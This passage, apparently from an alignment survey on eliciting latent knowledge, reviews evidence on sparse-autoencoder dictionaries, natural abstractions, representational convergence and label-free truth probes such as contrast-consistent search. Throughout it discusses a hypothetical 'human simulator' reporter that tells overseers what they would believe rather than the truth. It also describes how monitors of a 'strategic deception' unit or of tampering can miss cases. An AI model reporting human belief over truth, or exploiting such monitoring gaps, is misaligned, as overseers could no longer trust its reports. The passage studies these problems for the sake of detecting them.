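$$v = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} a_i e_i = \sum_{j=1}^{50} b_j s_j$$

If all 1,050 directions in a dictionary fired at their proper strengths, the dictionary would reconstruct $2v$ instead of $v$. So no dictionary can contain both sets and have every unit's activation match its variable.

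The sparsity penalty affects which set of directions an SAE learns. Suppose an elephant produces an activation of length one, the fifty attribute directions are perpendicular, and the elephant has every attribute to the same degree. An animal dictionary rebuilds the activation with one unit at strength 1, for an L1 penalty of 1. An attribute dictionary needs fifty units at about 0.14 each, for an L1 penalty of $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7.1. If the dictionary has room for a thousand animal units, training favours them, and the investigator never sees the furriness variable that the allergy reasoning depends on.

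A dictionary often doesn't have room for animal-style units, as one reader of an earlier version of the argument pointed out. A language model handles many subjects, but only about one at a time. In an example with invented numbers, a thousand subjects like this one would take a million animal-style units or 50,000 attribute-style units, so a dictionary of 65,000 units could hold only the attribute-style ones. This is a good reply to the claim that SAEs must miss the shared attributes, but it makes the outcome depend on the size of the dictionary, which has nothing to do with how the model works.

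Bushnaq guesses that overlaps like this are common, because a model contains many circuits and there is little reason for them to share one set of variables. He suggests first splitting the model's weights into simple circuits, then looking at which directions each circuit reads from and writes to.

### The Othello study

An early study tested an SAE on a model whose human-readable variables researchers already knew. The model had learned the board game Othello from transcripts of games, and probes trained on labelled data could read from its activations whether a square was empty, the player's own or the opponent's. The SAE had accurate units for only 9 of 180 such features. About 122 of its roughly 1,000 units fired at once. The study considered this enough, because a perfect description of the board would need 64, one per square.

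The author wanted to show by example that an SAE can find interpretable units in a model that has a human-understandable ontology, yet fail to find that ontology. The study shows this for one SAE. It provides little evidence about SAEs in general, because this one had tied weights and no decoder offset, and a critic expected both to make the result worse. The author also had not checked how well the model played when the SAE's reconstructions replaced its activations.

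The same critic suggested that the missing squares might be represented in combinations, with units for "A and B" and "A without B" instead of one for A, so that several units together would give the state of the board. An investigator who knows the rules of Othello could look for these combinations, but in the vault she would have to know which ones to look for.

### Dictionaries with random parts

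Researchers rarely know the right variables in advance, so they usually judge a dictionary by indirect tests. A dictionary that could not have learned the model's concepts should fail those tests. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by training SAEs while holding one component at or near random values. Their main experiments used SAEs with 73,728 units on Gemma-2-2B.

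In the "frozen decoder" version, the directions that units write are random and fixed. In the "frozen encoder" version, the directions that units read are random and fixed, so training can adjust only the units' firing thresholds and the directions they write. In the "soft-frozen decoder" version, training can change each written direction as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stays at 0.8 or above.

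The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active units per token. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE rebuilds. The probing test predicts a concept from a single unit, and guessing would score 0.50. The editing test changes units to alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and checks whether related facts stay the same.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
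|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The labels were nearly as accurate too, with an average score of 0.88 for the soft-frozen SAE and 0.90 for the fully trained one.

Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the baselines match trained SAEs is a little generous. They compare the trained SAE with the best baseline on each test, but no single baseline in the table matches it on every test. Across three layers in two models, the trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 in probing and 20 of 30 in editing.

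The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a useful direction learned in training. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning. This explains only part of the result, though. Raising the limit to 0.95, which caps the learned part at about 0.31, lowered the probing score only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

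If a random baseline scores almost as well as a trained dictionary, the score doesn't show whether the dictionary has recovered the model's concepts, though it may have. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new SAE train all three baselines beside it and report the gap on each test. For ontology identification, the result removes a reason for confidence, because an accurate label or a good probing score does little to show that a unit is one of the model's variables.

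Their simulation tests the dictionaries directly, because the researchers knew the true concepts. They made artificial activations from 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct size and sparsity. When all concepts were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while three other designs recovered almost none and still explained about 67% of the variance. When some concepts were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The simulation leaves out correlations between concepts, so these percentages may not carry over to a language model. Still, the bias towards common concepts suggests that a dictionary might miss tampering in the vault, because tampering is rare.

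### Networks that have learned nothing

Another check keeps the SAE intact and randomises the model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and on the same models before training.

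A language model wrote labels for 100 units from each SAE, then used the labels to judge whether the marked words in a passage were the right ones. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores were close to chance in a control that gave a word a new random vector each time it appeared.

A network with random weights has no learned concepts for an SAE to find, so the accurate labels must describe something else. The text itself is one candidate. Suppose the input to a layer is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse list of the things present in the text and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

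$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The sparse list $z$ is the same even though the directions have changed, so an SAE could recover it from a network that had learned nothing. Heap and colleagues found some support for this in small simulations. They also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, but did not settle which effect matters more.

The two kinds of SAE did differ in ways that the label scores did not reflect. Units from random networks tended to fire on one or a few words, while units from the later layers of trained networks fired on a wider variety, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The gap in label scores was also clearer in small models. An earlier informal test on the smallest Pythia model, by a researcher working with Aaron Mueller and David Bau, found that most units from the randomised network had no obvious pattern. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess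 in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

So trained SAEs seem to pick up something the model has learned, and Heap and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Their result means that an investigator cannot tell from a unit's label score alone whether the unit reflects something the model has learned or something in its input.

### Dictionaries that differ between runs

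If a model had one true list of concepts and SAEs recovered it, two SAEs trained on the same activations would find the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets their starting weights. They paired the units of two SAEs to maximize the average similarity between partners. A unit counted as shared if it and its partner had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both their encoder and decoder directions.

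Two SAEs with about 32,000 units each, trained on a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, shared 42% of their units. SAEs with 131,000 units trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the units in any one appeared in none of the others. Some of these unshared units had accurate labels, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An investigator with one dictionary is therefore probably missing interpretable units that another run would have found. Paulo and Belrose advise treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

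In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and found more agreement. On average, a unit had a close match in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of units reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the SAEs had only 16,384 units and the matching rule compared only the directions that units write.

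The units that rarely reappeared also mattered less. Removing some of the stable units damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. But as a group, the unstable units covered nearly the same part of the activation space in every run, so they were not random. A simulation by Gerasimov and colleagues suggests why. They made data from 100 directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, but their units for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions describe a plane about equally well, and different starting weights led to different sets.

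This makes seed dependence less damaging than it first appears. The model's concept may be present in every run but divided differently among a group of units each time. An investigator who reads one unit at a time could still miss it.

Gerasimov and colleagues also offer a partial fix. They collected units from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialised a new SAE with those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it was more stable than an ordinary SAE and reconstructed activations about as well. Stability also distinguishes trained networks from random ones, which label scores fail to do. When the researchers randomised GPT-2's weights, few units reappeared across runs, though many still had accurate labels.

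But a unit can recur in every run and still be wrong. The merged unit in the vault example lowers the loss whatever the starting weights, so it would probably look very stable. A unit for tampering might look less stable, because tampering is rare and the unstable units in GPT-2 fired less than half as often as the stable ones. A dictionary built from the most stable units could then leave out the unit that detects tampering.

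### The shapes that each design can find

Averaging over seeds cannot remove a bias that every run shares, and each type of SAE has one. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, show that the common encoders all move a list of numbers to the nearest point in some allowed set, or combine steps of this kind. For ReLU and TopK SAEs, the unit activations are

$$u = \arg\min_{\pi \in S}\ \|\pi - (W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})\|_2^2$$

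For a ReLU SAE, the set $S$ contains every list without negative numbers. For a TopK SAE, it contains only those with at most $K$ nonzero entries.

The choice of $S$ limits where a unit can fire. A ReLU unit fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it suits concepts that such a boundary can separate. Suppose the predictor represents one missing object by an activation of length one and two missing objects by an activation of length two in the same direction. No ReLU unit, with or without an offset, can fire at length one without also firing at zero or two, so no unit would fire only when exactly one object is missing.

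A TopK SAE keeps only the $K$ most active units for each input. This allows more complex boundaries, but because $K$ is the same for every input, the SAE suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that concepts in language models differ in this respect, with the days of the week arranged on a circle in two dimensions and truth along a single direction. They designed an SAE called SpaDE to allow for both complex boundaries and differing numbers of dimensions, and report that it found concepts the other SAEs missed.

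Their result explains how two dictionaries can both rebuild activations well and still disagree about which concepts a model has. It does not show that existing SAEs miss truth or belief in particular. If truth lies along one direction, a ReLU SAE may be well suited to it. But to choose the right SAE, a designer has to know how the model arranges its concepts, which is part of what she hoped to learn from the dictionary.

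### Missing a theft without imitating anyone

A dictionary that reflects its data or its design can go wrong even on scenes that people judge easily. Labels from those scenes can then expose some of its errors, whereas a viewer's labels can never expose a human simulator. More varied data or a different design might fix the dictionary's errors.

A dictionary unit that seems to match a concept can still miss important cases of it. StefanHex imagines a sparse autoencoder trained on a language model's activations as it plays the strategy games Civilization and Risk. The autoencoder finds a unit that seems to mean "strategic deception". In this scenario, the model's deception comes from a broader variable for power dynamics, and the model has no separate variable for strategic deception. The broader variable happened to produce a distinct cluster of activations in those games. Someone who monitors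 the unit would miss deception that arises from the same variable in other settings.

To illustrate this with numbers in the vault example, suppose the predictor uses three perpendicular unit vectors: $r$ for "an object has gone", $n$ for "an alarm is ringing" and $s$ for "something covers the lens". The dictionary's training data contain robberies with the alarm ringing (activation $r + n$) and camera maintenance (activation $s$). A TopK SAE with $K = 1$ and tied weights can reconstruct both activations perfectly with two units, $(r + n)/\sqrt{2}$ and $s$, which the investigator labels "robbery" and "maintenance".

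Suppose a quiet thief puts a picture of the diamond over the lens and takes the real one, so the activation is $r + s$. The maintenance unit scores 1 and the robbery unit about 0.71, and the SAE keeps only the higher. The investigator reads "maintenance", and all of $r$, which records the theft, is left in the reconstruction error. This result doesn't depend on anyone's belief about the diamond, and a viewer wouldn't think "maintenance" either. The predictor still represents the theft and can use it to forecast the footage.

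Units that come from the input could also reproduce the viewer's mistake. If an SAE trained on a random network can recover patterns in the text, one trained on the vault's predictor might recover patterns in the footage, including a unit for frames that show a diamond. That unit would fire on both real footage and the thief's picture. Whenever the picture is convincing, it would give the same wrong answer as the human simulator, even if the predictor had no representation of what people believe.

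## The case that human and model concepts largely coincide

The doubts about dictionaries would matter less if the predictor represented the world much as people do. Its variables would then include something close to "the diamond is in the room", so the translator could be short. ARC would also have less reason to fear that the translator would grow without limit as predictors grow.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

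John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks human and model concepts will probably largely coincide. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that for most physical systems, a short summary holds everything about the system that matters far away from it, that people's everyday concepts are these summaries, and that many different kinds of mind learn roughly the same ones. For example, a gear contains a vast number of moving atoms, but the rest of the gearbox depends only on the gear's angle of rotation, so anyone who wants to predict the gearbox has a reason to track that angle.

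Wentworth (2024) writes in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* that if the hypothesis fails badly, a faithful translation of human concepts into an AI system's variables might be too long to fit in the system. The discussion of his post gives the example of a system that predicts everything by simulating quantum fields, which could forecast what people will say without using any variable for a person. Wentworth would consider a 99% chance of catastrophe reasonable if the hypothesis failed this badly. He puts 10–20% on Yudkowsky being basically right to reject it.

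### When a translation must exist

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result about two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's hidden variable accounts for all the dependence between the observations:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

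Alice wants a guarantee that her variable $\Lambda^A$ is a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses. She has one exactly when either observation alone is enough to work hers out:

$$\Lambda^A = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. Any large chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once it is known, the details of one chunk give no further information about another. The second condition is necessary because Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his hidden variable. It is sufficient because Bob's variable must contain any information the two observations share.

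The guarantee covers less in the vault example. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the two halves of the video, and suppose the thief hung his screen before the recording began. Either half is enough to tell whether the footage shows a diamond, so that fact must be a function of the predictor's variables if they account for all the dependence between the halves. The guarantee therefore covers what the viewer would believe, but not whether the diamond is really there, because that can't be determined from either half. The predictor may still represent the truth, and other observations, such as readings from a scale under the diamond, might bring it within the guarantee until a thief learned to fake them too.

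Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version that tolerates small errors, measured by the remaining uncertainty. If 1% of the scenes that show a diamond are tampered, footage showing a diamond leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss. By that measure, the viewer's belief is already a good translation of "the diamond is there". Neither version limits the function's length, so a translation may exist but take too much computation to use.

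### Yudkowsky's reply

Wentworth thought Yudkowsky rejected natural abstractions, citing Yudkowsky's earlier claim that an AI system is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". But Yudkowsky replied that it wouldn't surprise him to find distinct thoughts about electrons in such a system. He expects less overlap for concepts about actions and affordances (what one can do with a thing), and much less for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on how the thinker itself works.

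His example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand". A system without anything like effort might lack this concept and instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them. He considers human values heavily reflective. He also guessed that more of his disagreement with Wentworth was about a separate question, whether machine learning can reliably point a system at a chosen goal even when a fairly short translation exists.

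Wentworth answered about a year and a half later. He agreed that an AI system wouldn't use "easy to understand" in its own thinking the way a person does. But he thought, without much confidence, that any system that predicts people might need a concept of what people find easy.

"The diamond is in the room" seems to belong in the same category as electrons. A former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, recalls him citing carbon atoms in diamond as a stable concept. "A viewer would think the diamond is there" is harder to classify. A person may judge it by imagining herself in front of the screen, which makes it partly reflective for her. But for the predictor, it is a fact about people in the outside world, so Wentworth's answer applies.

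### Readable units in Claude and GPT-4

In May 2024 Anthropic reported sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million units for its model Claude 3 Sonnet. OpenAI soon published similar work on GPT-4. One participant in the discussion of Wentworth's post called the results "pretty conclusive evidence" for Wentworth's side, because most of the units seemed to match obvious human concepts. The Golden Gate Bridge, for instance, was related to Alcatraz, San Francisco, bridges and tourist destinations. The participant argued that it wouldn't matter if the models also had concepts of their own, as long as they could describe ours briefly.

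The same participant found the overlap unsurprising, since these models learned to predict text that people wrote. That seems right, but it means the units are decent evidence about language models and much weaker evidence about a predictor trained on camera footage or anything else people didn't write.

Others replied that the dictionaries had recovered only a small part of what the models compute. When a 16-million-unit dictionary's reconstructions replace GPT-4's activations, GPT-4 predicts text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. The dictionary is therefore missing something important, though the 10% figure doesn't measure the share of GPT-4's concepts it holds. Gao's doubts about whether the units' labels are accurate apply here too.

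The evidence is also subject to selection, because people recognise units that match concepts they already have and see other units as noise. The readable units would therefore match human concepts even if many of the model's variables did not. In the DECODE study, experts considered only about half of one dictionary's units well explained, and nobody knows how many of the rest reflect flaws in the dictionary and how many represent unfamiliar concepts.

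### Whether models converge on one another

Researchers can avoid some of this selection by comparing models directly, without naming any concepts. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Wider networks, which have more numbers per layer, score higher on many similarity measures even when their representations are unrelated. Deeper networks also score higher when researchers report only the best match among all pairs of layers. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which inputs correspond and counting only similarity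 above the level that shuffling produces. The trend towards convergence then largely disappeared from measures of overall geometry, but different models still represented the same inputs as close neighbours.

The best recent evidence for convergence comes from You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*. They used the same correction and began with the neighbour score:

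$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_X(i) \cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

Here $N_X(i)$ is the set of the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in one model, and $N_Y(i)$ is the same for the other. A second score measures agreement on large-scale structure. For each model, all the inputs are connected by the shortest possible network of links, and the score is the number of links that the two networks share. Agreement on both scores generally rose with the models' capacity. When the models also had to agree on distances, agreement was weaker and the upward trend flattened. So larger models seem to agree increasingly on which things are related, but much less on how closely.

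This could be true of two models that disagree about every tampered scene. Suppose 10 of 1,000 scenes are tampered, $k$ is 10, and the models agree about everything else. One model places the tampered scenes among robberies and the other among normal scenes. The tampered scenes then share no neighbours across the models, which lowers the score by 0.01. Each tampered scene also appears in about ten other scenes' lists in each model that don't include it in the other model, which lowers the score by roughly another 0.02. The score would still be about 0.97.

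*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compares models of molecules, materials and proteins that differ in architecture, training task and input type, and reports that their representations become more alike as their performance improves. This partly answers critics of the convergence hypotheses, who argue that models agree because they learn from the same human photographs and text. People still chose the datasets, but agreement about molecules is hard to attribute to how people describe things.

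### Agreement with people as models improve

Models could converge on one another and still move away from people. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) gives the strongest evidence for this. Vision networks used to match primate perception and neural responses more closely as they became more accurate. On three benchmarks, Linsley and colleagues found that this improvement has levelled off, and in some cases reversed, as networks reach human or superhuman accuracy. They suggest that the networks may have adopted visual strategies primates don't use. The result concerns perception, so a network could use unfamiliar cues and still form an ordinary concept of a diamond.

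For language, *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) reports that larger models generally match people better, but not on ratings of emotion or animacy. The paper suggests that scaling helps less with concepts that depend on feeling, agency or social inference. This fits Yudkowsky's ordering fairly well, though neither emotion nor animacy is reflective in quite his sense.

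So far, reinforcement learning seems to change language models less than supervised fine-tuning on example answers does, although it might be expected to pull them further from human concepts because it rewards results instead of imitation. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared models before and after each kind of training, using sparse dictionaries that cover both versions. Supervised fine-tuning added many new units and erased others, while reinforcement learning added relatively few. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked a model through training on mathematics with one fixed dictionary per layer. The changes were mostly in late layers and mainly affected formatting, such as breaks between steps, not the content of the problems.

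*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) measured directions for seven concepts, including sycophancy and power-seeking, and found that reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards tended to preserve the separation within each concept. But even a large change could bring a model's concepts closer to people's. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning made models' concepts more human-like and that reinforcement learning had a weaker effect, although few models were available to compare.

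All these language models had learned from human text before reinforcement learning began. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, is a better test of what happens without human text. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero that seem to go beyond existing human knowledge. After studying examples, four top grandmasters got better at positions that illustrated these concepts. So a system can develop concepts that people lack, and people can still learn at least some of them.

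### Why shared concepts do not select the translator

Suppose the hypothesis is true and the predictor uses the same concepts we do. "The diamond is there" and "a person would think the diamond is there" are both human concepts, so the predictor may well have a variable for each. The translator reads the first variable and the simulator reads the second. Shared concepts make both reporters shorter, and we still can't use the labelled scenes to tell them apart.

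In an example with invented lengths, a full model of the viewer's reasoning takes a million bits to describe, and a procedure for reading a variable the predictor already has takes 100 bits.

| The predictor has a variable for | Translator's length | Simulator's length | Reporter with the lower complexity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond only | 100 | 1,000,000 | Translator |
| The viewer's belief only | Unknown, perhaps millions | 100 | Simulator |
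| Both | 100 | 100 | Neither |
| Neither | Unknown | 1,000,000 | Depends on the translation |

A predictor that shares our concepts of objects but has none for our minds would be the best case for the translator. Yudkowsky's ordering, though generally more pessimistic about AI concepts, makes this case more likely than Wentworth's view does, at least for systems that didn't learn from human text. But the advantage could easily disappear in the vault example, where a reporter can imitate the viewer just by reading what the footage shows.

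One participant in the discussion of Wentworth's post described something close to the worst case. They doubt the natural abstraction hypothesis but expect powerful AI systems to understand people very well. An adult can follow a four-year-old who explains politics in terms of Good people and Evil people, and predict what the child will say, without believing the world works that way. If AI systems come to see our concepts like this, we will easily read our own beliefs from them but may find it very hard to translate what they know.

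If a model shares a human concept, a translator may need to read only one variable, which a linear probe or a single dictionary unit could do. A few examples may be enough to get close to the right variable. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have done most of the work of finding possible meanings before they hear the word. The examples still have to distinguish between those meanings. A child who has seen only real diamonds can't tell from them whether the word also covers convincing glass ones.

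The correct labels would also exist in plain English, so a labeller could at least consider them. If the predictor's variable matched no human concept, even a labeller who knew the truth about every scene would have no short description to write.

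## Whether models represent truth separately from human belief

All four positions on dictionaries depend on what models represent, because a dictionary can have separate units for truth and human belief only if the activations contain both. Researchers have studied this in language models, using text where they know both the right answer and what a character believes.

### Contrast-consistent search

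Contrast-consistent search, the label-free method that Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022, starts with a list of yes-or-no questions. The investigator writes each question $q_i$ out twice, once followed by "Yes" ($x_i^+$) and once by "No" ($x_i^-$), and records the model's activations for both. The most obvious difference between the two texts is the last word. To remove it, she subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation and does the same for "No". A linear probe then turns each result into a probability $p$ that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise

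$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big)$$

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve this by always assigning 0.5 to both, so the second term, the confidence loss, rewards it for making one of the probabilities small. A probe that gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2 has a total loss of $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$, compared with 0.25 for a probe that gives both 0.5.

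The loss does not determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Reversing all of a consistent probe's answers leaves its loss unchanged, so Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the better result.

Across five models and ten datasets, contrast-consistent search answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average. Comparing the probabilities the models gave to the two answers, adjusted for bias towards one of them, got 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels got 83.7%. The team also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompts to mislead the models. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of contrast-consistent search on the same model did not fall.

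This is good evidence that a label-free search can find something close to the right answer even when the model's output is wrong. But it gives no reason to think the search finds truth rather than human belief, because the datasets covered questions that people usually answer correctly, such as whether a film review is positive.

### A character's opinion instead of the answer

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that minimizing the loss does not select for knowledge. Let $h$ be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. A probe with $p(x_i^+) = h(q_i)$ and $p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$ has zero loss, because its two probabilities add up to one and the smaller is always zero.

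In the vault example, let the probe $h$ be 1 when a viewer would think the diamond is present. This probe has zero loss on every scene, including the tampered ones, and so does the probe that reports the truth. Training without labels removes the penalty that mislabelled scenes impose on the direct translator, but the translator and the human simulator still have the same loss.

A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Replacing both of a trained probe's probabilities with one minus their values, wherever it disagrees with some other rule, gives a new probe that follows that rule. Under a slightly corrected version of the loss, the new probe does no worse than the original. Neither theorem shows that a linear probe can express every such rule or that training would find such a probe. The probe that training finds depends on what is most prominent in the activations, so Farquhar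 and colleagues tested that directly.

They compared contrast-consistent search with two simpler label-free methods. One finds the first principal component of the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations, which is the direction along which those differences vary most. The other sorts the activations into two clusters. They ran the main experiments on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and trained each method from 50 random starting points.

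In the first experiment, the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. All three methods fell to 50% accuracy on whether the review was positive, no better than guessing. The two simpler methods mostly sorted the reviews by the added word, and a substantial number of the contrast-consistent probes did so perfectly.

The second experiment replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews, then stated that she thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. The methods now predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive.

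This closely resembles the human simulator, but Farquhar and colleagues point out another explanation. The probes may have detected only whether the answer at the end of the prompt matched the word in Alice's stated opinion, without using any representation of what she believes. The prompt also said that everyone copies Alice's answers, which makes her answer a good prediction of what comes next.

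A third experiment did not state the opinion. The model saw examples that Alice had answered, then had to identify the topic of a new text. Alice dislikes capitalism, so she always answered wrongly when the topic was a company and correctly otherwise. The contrast-consistent probes differed only in their random starting weights, but on new texts about companies, almost half gave Alice's wrong answer and the rest gave the right one. The two simpler methods mostly stayed accurate.

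The activations contained both answers in these experiments. When plotted, the activations from the film-review experiment formed two large groups for Alice's opinion, each with smaller groups inside it for the review's real sentiment. Probes trained on correct labels also worked well in every experiment. The label-free methods failed because they had to return a single direction, and the correct answer was not the most prominent feature in the activations.

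Another test, closer to ordinary human error, used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead people and language models to repeat common misconceptions. The three methods did poorly with a standard prompt and better when the prompt began with instructions to take each question literally and avoid common myths, although the pattern was less systematic in other models. An investigator who doesn't know the answers would have no principled way to choose between these prompts.

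### Whether better consistency tests would help

Farquhar and colleagues expect later label-free methods to have the same problem. Besides consistency under negation, a method might, for example, require that a claim and its logical consequences get compatible probabilities. This would probably exclude "Banana", but a capable model can represent what people believe, and their beliefs are mostly consistent too. A search for consistent features could therefore return a person's view instead of the model's own.

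They also reject Burns's argument that only a few candidates would pass such tests. Predicting internet text is easier for a model that represents the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people, so there could be many candidates. Their experiments do not settle this, because every prompt with an opinion mentioned Alice, and Burns's argument already made an exception for people mentioned in the prompt.

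*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes reducing the influence of the prominent feature before the search begins, by sorting the activations into clusters and subtracting each cluster's average. If the clusters match "Banana" and "Shed", this removes most of the difference between them. The method relies on clustering to find the unwanted feature, and it could also remove information about truth if the two are closely related.

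### A professor's answer, punctuation and tense

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested newer methods with distractions that were less artificial. The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with no training beyond its initial training on text, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. For each problem, the model was given one correct and one incorrect solution and had to judge which was better.

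The researchers then gave one of the two solutions, chosen at random, an irrelevant feature. In one version the prompt included "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by that solution's answer. In another version the solution had extra punctuation, and in a third it was in the past or future tense instead of the present. Since the choice was random, these features gave no information about which solution was correct.

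They tested several methods:

- In bootstrapped prompting, the model labels a set of examples, then labels them again with its own earlier answers as worked examples. Previous work had found that this produces labels about as accurate as those from the more expensive algorithm in *Unsupervised Elicitation*.
- The label-free probes were contrast-consistent search and the first principal component.
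- The easy-to-hard probe learned from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that it would also work on the word problems.
- The mixed probe minimised a weighted sum of the contrast-consistent loss on the word problems and an ordinary labelled loss on the easy statements.
- The ensembles combined the scores of 128 or 256 probes, which were either random directions or the leading principal components.

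The more prominent the added feature, the more accuracy fell.

| Feature added to one solution | Accuracy of most methods, compared with unmodified problems |
|---|---|
| A professor agrees with its answer | More than 10 percentage points lower |
| Extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Within 5 points |
| Past or future tense | Within 2 points |

The professor's answer is the closest of the three to a human belief, and it hurt the probes' performance the most. If anything, the test overstated how well the fully label-free probes work, because the researchers used the correct answers to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true".

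Two further tests used features already present in the data. LIAR is a collection of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with separate labels for whether each statement is correct and which side it favours. Every method's answers followed political leaning when the prompt asked about it. When the prompt asked whether the statement was correct, every method except the ensembles of principal components still gave answers that matched the leaning better than the facts.

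Civil Comments contains comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting tracked toxicity at least about as well as sexual explicitness.

The mathematics result is the most informative for ELK because the same methods did better on the same problems without the professor. The LIAR result is harder to interpret because a model of this size may not represent whether many political claims are correct, which would leave little for a probe to detect.

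Canavan and colleagues hoped that an ensemble would contain the right direction even if the most prominent direction was wrong, and that easy labelled examples would exclude irrelevant features. Both methods helped in some cases, such as the ensembles of principal components on LIAR, but neither helped reliably. Rescaling the probes so that none dominated an ensemble reduced accuracy on the problems with a professor. *Cluster-norm* did not appreciably improve either label-free probe on those problems.

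One ensemble would not solve the vault problem because of how it weights its probes. Each probe's weight is proportional to $e^{(A - 0.5)/0.1}$, where $A$ is its ranking accuracy on the easy examples, meaning how often it scores a true statement above a false one. A probe with $A = 0.9$ therefore counts about 55 times as much as one at chance ($A = 0.5$), which should exclude a probe that tracks punctuation. But a probe for truth and a probe for the viewer's belief have the same $A$ on scenes that people judge correctly, so they get the same weight.

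### The quirky models

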